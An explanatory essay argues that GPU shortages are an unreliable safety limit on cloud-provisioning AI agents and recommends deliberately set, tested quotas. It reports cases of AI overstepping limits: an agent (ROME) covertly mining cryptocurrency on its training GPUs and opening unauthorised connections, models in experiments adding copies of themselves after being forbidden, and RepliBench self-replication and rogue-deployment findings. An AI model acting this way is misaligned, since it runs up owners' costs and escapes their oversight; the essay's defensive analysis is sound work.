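An owner whose agent gets capacity errors day after day may see no reason to lower the account's quota. The quota might allow 32 machines, but the agent has never held more than three. Few owners would write this down as a safety policy. It is easy to drift into, though, because lowering a quota takes some effort and appears to change nothing. The reasoning depends on four claims:

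1. The harm people fear from an agent that can provision machines takes many scarce GPUs.
2. Nobody can get many scarce GPUs at will.
3. The shortage will last as long as the agent runs.
4. The shortage affects this agent's account.

If all four claims are true, a loose quota does little harm, because the agent runs out of available hardware long before it reaches its quota. This is sometimes the case. For example, an agent with an hour to work and a small on-demand account won't get the thousand H100s its plan needs. The claims are much weaker for an agent that runs for weeks or could do damage with ordinary machines.

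### Harm without scarce GPUs

In November 2025, intruders with stolen credentials used several AWS customers' accounts to mine cryptocurrency. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, they looked up the quotas to see how many machines they could start, and had miners running within ten minutes of getting in. They treated the quota as a target, creating groups of machines that could each grow to 999 and then launching more machines one by one to use up what remained. They sought ordinary CPU machines on demand and older accelerators, such as V100s and A100s, on spot, so a shortage of H100s would not have protected these customers. AWS attributes the work to scripts and doesn't mention AI agents.

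An agent could run up a bill the same way by mistake. CPUs were scarcer in 2026 than before, but in the records Mao and colleagues compared, spot CPU machines were available at least 95.6% of the time.

Copies of an agent may not need a GPU either. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran agents on a cluster to see how many copies of themselves they would start, in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. Agents with an open model got four A800 GPUs. Agents that called a company's hosted model got 8 vCPUs, 32 GB of memory and no GPU, because the model ran on the company's hardware. A quota of 800 vCPUs for ordinary machines would cover a hundred setups of that size.

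An agent that runs its own model needs a GPU, but it might not need a scarce one. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes how models with fewer than 30 billion parameters increasingly run on low-cost hardware, partly through quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. At four bits each, 30 billion parameters take up 15 GB, which fits in the 24 GB of memory on a single L4 GPU.

Copies that call a hosted model depend on the company that hosts it, which can see the traffic and cut it off. Small models are also less capable than the best ones. An agent that wanted to train a large model, or run thousands of copies of a leading open one, would need a great many recent GPUs, and for training they would have to be close together. Scarcity is most severe for large blocks of recent GPUs. No cloud could offer the Livermore researchers 256 GPUs of any recent model, even though they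 had money to spare. Scarcity therefore gives some protection against very large computing projects, but almost none against a surprise bill.

### Getting GPUs despite refusals

A capacity error blocks only one request, and software can send another. A program that keeps retrying and holds on to whatever it gets may fill its quota within days. Some advance bookings don't use the ordinary quota. Li and colleagues found that at almost any time, at least one of the regions they tracked had spot H100s available.

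Finding one machine is much easier than finding 32, however. Suppose an agent has quota for four machines in each of eight regions. Each region has machines free 28.6% of the time, the share that Jeong and colleagues measured for spot H100s in one AWS region, and shortages in different regions are unrelated. At a random moment:

- the chance that at least one region has machines is 93%
- the average number of regions with machines is 2.3
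- the chance that all eight have machines is about 1 in 22,000.

An agent that tried to provision GPUs in every region at once would usually succeed in only two or three. This protects against sudden growth by giving people hours or days to notice it.

Scarcity offers less protection if the agent can keep the machines it gets, because the regions then don't all need to have machines available at the same time. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which the longest spot shortage in a region lasted 72 hours. If no shortage in the eight regions lasted longer than that, and the agent got and kept four machines from each region as soon as it had some, the agent would hold all 32 within three days. It would probably lose some spot machines along the way, but it would keep on-demand machines until someone stopped them or the money ran out.

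Scarcity also makes growth more expensive. This helps if the account has a firm budget, but not much if the only check is a bill that arrives the next business day.

Large purchases are also hard to hide, because AWS records the purchase of a Capacity Block in the account's activity log. The owner can't cancel the purchase, but someone who reads the log the next morning can still stop the agent from using the machines. An agent that has retried thousands of times is also easy to notice if someone has set up an alert for capacity errors.

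### How long the shortage lasts

Unlike a quota, which normally stays in place until someone changes it, a shortage can end overnight. In one Singapore zone, spot H100s went from almost no shortage to completely unavailable within a week. The reverse can also happen, and the first sign of it may be a launch that succeeds.

How much this matters depends on how long the agent runs. The table uses two invented rates at which a local shortage might end:

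| Length of the agent's run | Chance the shortage lasts throughout, if it has a 2% chance of ending each day | The same, with a 0.5% chance each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% | 99.5% |
| 1 week | 87% | 97% |
| 10 weeks | 24% | 70% |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 16% |

The assumption that GPU availability will be about the same tomorrow as today is fairly safe for an overnight job, but it could easily fail for an agent that runs for ten weeks, like the one Safdar and Saadeldin used for research.

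Even during an industry-wide shortage, 20 H100 machines could be free in Ohio on a Thursday night. Amazon's chief executive expects AWS to be short of capacity through 2027. That forecast may well be right, but it covers the market as a whole, so it doesn't show that scarcity would work as a safety limit in a particular place at a particular time.

The owner also usually wants the shortage to end so that the agent can do its intended work. When it ends, an owner who relied on the shortage for safety loses that protection.

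### Accounts with hardware of their own

Customers who can't tolerate capacity errors buy reservations, which end the shortage for their accounts. Sochat and Milroy also think providers probably rank customers by reputation and spending, and give the higher tiers better access. If they are right, scarcity restrains an agent least in a big spender's account, where the agent could do the most.

An agent can also misuse machines that are already running. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that while ROME, a model for coding and other agent tasks, was being trained, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team compared the times of the alerts with their training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, although they had first suspected a misconfiguration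 or a break-in. Without being prompted to do either, the agent had diverted GPUs from its own training to mining and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

The firewall caught the mining. The team's description doesn't include the number of GPUs or hours, so the scale is unclear. But neither scarcity nor a quota could have prevented it, because the agent didn't need a new machine.

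AI companies are the extreme case of accounts with plenty of hardware. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents used inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge. The finding concerns only whether such a deployment could start. The word "minimal" suggests a small deployment, which would presumably need only a small fraction of the companies' hardware, so a shortage of on-demand GPUs at public clouds would hardly affect it.

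Most accounts that agents use are probably on-demand with no reservation, so they do face GPU shortages. A reserved pool has a fixed size, so with the right quotas and permissions it can also limit what an agent provisions. But the owner chose that limit, so it isn't evidence that scarcity works as a safety limit.

### Evaluations of agents that acquire compute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models could copy themselves across the internet, which would require them to obtain computing power. AISI's *RepliBench* has 20 evaluations covering four abilities: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), acquiring money and computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. AISI runs the evaluations in isolation, with simulated cloud providers and payment services where it can.

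In the first results, from 2025, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. A task counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Models were good at using compute providers' websites and choosing machines of a suitable size, but they failed the identity checks completely and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. In the accompanying paper, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

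AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of these evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Obtaining compute and money remained among the easier steps. AISI still thought those models, which are now more than a year old, were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing.

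These results are only indirect evidence about scarcity. A simulated provider doesn't have to run out of GPUs, so a model could pass the test and then repeatedly get capacity errors from a real cloud. On the other hand, identity checks were one of the obstacles that stopped the models in AISI's tests, and an agent that works with its owner's credentials doesn't face them because the owner has already passed them.

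Zhang and colleagues studied how many resources agents take when they already have access. In one task, an agent had to restore an overloaded service and could do so by adding copies of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 added an average of two copies per trial and never exceeded the number needed. Qwen-2.5-72B added an average of 6.6 and exceeded the number needed in all ten trials. Zhang and colleagues call this uncontrolled self-replication. That is a strong term for adding too many servers to a service the agent was told to restore, but the result is still good evidence of overuse.

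Zhang and colleagues then told four of the models that they were not permitted to consume any cluster resources:

| Model | Trials out of ten in which it added copies | After the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B, without step-by-step reasoning | 10 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 10 |

The paper praises the Claude models for stopping all replication, but its results show Claude Sonnet 4 adding copies in every trial. When the instructions also said the agent would be shut down if it failed, o4-mini went from two trials to three. The paper presents this as a concerning tendency, but a difference of one trial in ten could be chance.

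In another task, which comes closer to a shortage, the prompt told each agent that the cluster was short of resources and that services might be scaled down. An automatic process then scaled them down. Claude Sonnet 4 now started more copies than necessary in 90% of trials, with 63 copies in total. The prompt also told the agent to keep its service continuously available, which encouraged it to start extra copies. Even so, telling an agent that resources were scarce did not reliably make it use fewer.

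*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar experiment and warns in particular about agents that disregard resource quotas. That warning applies mainly to quotas stated only in an agent's instructions, not to those a cloud provider enforces.

### Scarcity compared with a chosen limit

A chosen limit here means a quota that the owner deliberately sets close to what the agent needs. Google Cloud's *Implement common use cases* explains that customers can request a lower quota for a project, a folder of projects or a whole organisation.

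| | Scarcity | A chosen quota |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it? | Nobody. It results from supply, other customers' demand and the provider's allocation rules | The owner, up to what the provider will grant |
| Is its value known? | No | Yes |
| Is it stable? | No, it can change within hours | Yes, unless a person, an agent or an automatic tool changes it |
| Does it cover all resources? | No, only what happens to be scarce | No, only one account and usually one region and machine family |
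| Does reaching it alert anyone? | Only the program that sent the request, unless the owner sets up an alert | The same, though providers offer ready-made warnings |

The chosen quota is clearly better on the first two points. The owner can look up the number, multiply it by the price of a machine, and decide whether the total cost is acceptable. A capacity error doesn't reveal how many machines the agent could have had, so the owner can't calculate that total from it.

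A quota's advantage in stability over a hardware shortage is smaller than it seems, because providers encourage customers to let quotas rise. AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management*, a page of reliability advice, suggests considering automatic requests for more quota. That is sensible for a shop that expects heavy website traffic in December. In November 2025, AWS began offering a feature that adjusts quotas to match usage (AWS, 2025). Google has a similar tool that customers can switch on. According to Google Cloud, it tries to raise a quota by about 10 to 20% when peak usage nears the limit, and it never lowers one. The tool covers GPU quotas, including the worldwide total.

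During a shortage, a tool that raises quotas as usage approaches them leaves GPU quotas alone, because usage never gets near them. When supply returns and the agent fills its quota, the tool starts raising the quota just as it begins to limit the agent. Four increases of 20% would double the quota, as would eight of 10%. Google's tool does not adjust a quota if the owner has set a manual cap on it.

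An agent may also be able to request more quota itself. Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud Quotas remote MCP server* describes a service that lets AI agents view quotas and, with the right permissions, change the values they request. One tool, listed in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, requests an increase and includes a written justification. Google recommends giving agents a separate identity so that owners can control and monitor the agents' actions. An owner who wants the quota to act as a limit should let that identity view quotas but not change them.

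Neither a GPU shortage nor a GPU quota stops anyone from provisioning CPU machines. The owner can set more quotas for other machine families and regions, but can't extend a shortage to them.

The warnings work better when the quota is close to what the agent needs. AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management* offers notifications at 80% and 95% of a quota. With a quota of four machines, the fourth machine triggers both. With a quota of 32 in one region, the first warning comes at the 26th machine, long after an agent that needs four should have stopped. For quotas that support automatic increases, owners also have to leave that option off, or AWS will request more quota instead of sending the 80% warning.

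### Quota in many regions

Searching for scarce hardware is itself a common reason for having too much quota. A customer who needs four eight-GPU instances, and doesn't know which region will have them, needs quota for four wherever the software might look. SkyPilot's *Requesting Quota Increase* explains how to apply, and Azure's form lets users select several regions at once. With eight regions, the account can run

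8 regions × 4 instances = 32 instances

Each of the eight quotas would look right in a review because it allows exactly the four instances needed, but together they allow 32. At the lowest list price for an AWS machine with eight H100s, four instances cost about $5,300 a day and 32 cost about $42,300.

The total could be even higher with the older machines, which have eight A100s each. AWS counts vCPUs, so the same quotas would allow 64 of them. If the customer also had spot quotas of the same size, the total would be 128 machines with 1,024 GPUs.

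On Google, the worldwide GPU quota can limit the total across regions. An owner who sets it to 32 GPUs can search all eight regions but run only four eight-GPU instances in total. AWS and Azure limit GPU machines region by region, so the owner has to count machines across regions some other way, for example with a program that sends every request on the agent's behalf. The program only works as a limit if the agent has no credentials of its own.

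Owners have a reason to keep extra quota. According to SkyPilot, a request for more usually takes a few days to review, and providers sometimes refuse one because they are short of machines. The shortage that makes a loose quota look harmless therefore also makes it hard to regain once given up. A fair compromise might be to keep quota only in the two or three regions where the agent has found machines, and accept that it will sometimes have to wait.

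### Limits that nobody has tested

Shortages can hide faults in provisioning software. Safety engineers call a fault latent if it stays unnoticed until some other event exposes it. For example, a script might request four machines in each of eight regions at once, in the hope that one region will have some. During a shortage it usually gets four machines or none, so its author thinks it works. When all eight regions have machines available, the script starts 32 instead of the intended four.

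As long as capacity errors stop the agent before it reaches its quota, problems with the quota stay hidden. The owner may have set it in the wrong region or for the wrong machine family. Someone may have raised it for a project that has since ended, or given the agent permission to book machines that don't count towards it.

The chance of a hidden fault grows with the time since the last test. If there is a 2% chance each month that some change spoils the limit, the chance that it no longer works after n months without a test is

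1 − 0.98ⁿ

Suppose an account limit has a 2% chance of failing each month, and nobody tests it. After two years, the chance that it has failed is 38%. If the owner tests the limit every month and repairs any fault, the chance never rises above 2%. The 2% is invented, but engineers regularly test rarely used equipment for the same reason.

A latent fault in Google's own quota software caused an outage in 2025. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), Google added new quota checks on May 29 to Service Control, a system that handles requests to its cloud. It released the change region by region to catch problems early, but the faulty code "was never exercised during this rollout" because it ran only after a certain kind of policy change. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) compares the rollout to placing land mines across the regions. On June 12, someone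 made that kind of policy change, and many Google Cloud products began returning errors.

Google's fault is only loosely comparable to an owner's untested quota, because it blocked legitimate requests, while an untested quota might let too many through. But in both cases, a long period without trouble was no evidence that the part that had never run would work. The return of GPU supply could expose a faulty quota, much as Google's policy change exposed its fault, and it could do so in several regions in the same week.

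An owner may be able to test a quota even during a shortage. If the quota is four machines, the owner can make an all-or-nothing request for five. As with a reserved pool, only a quota error confirms that the limit works. If all five machines start, the limit has failed, and the owner pays for running them for a few minutes.
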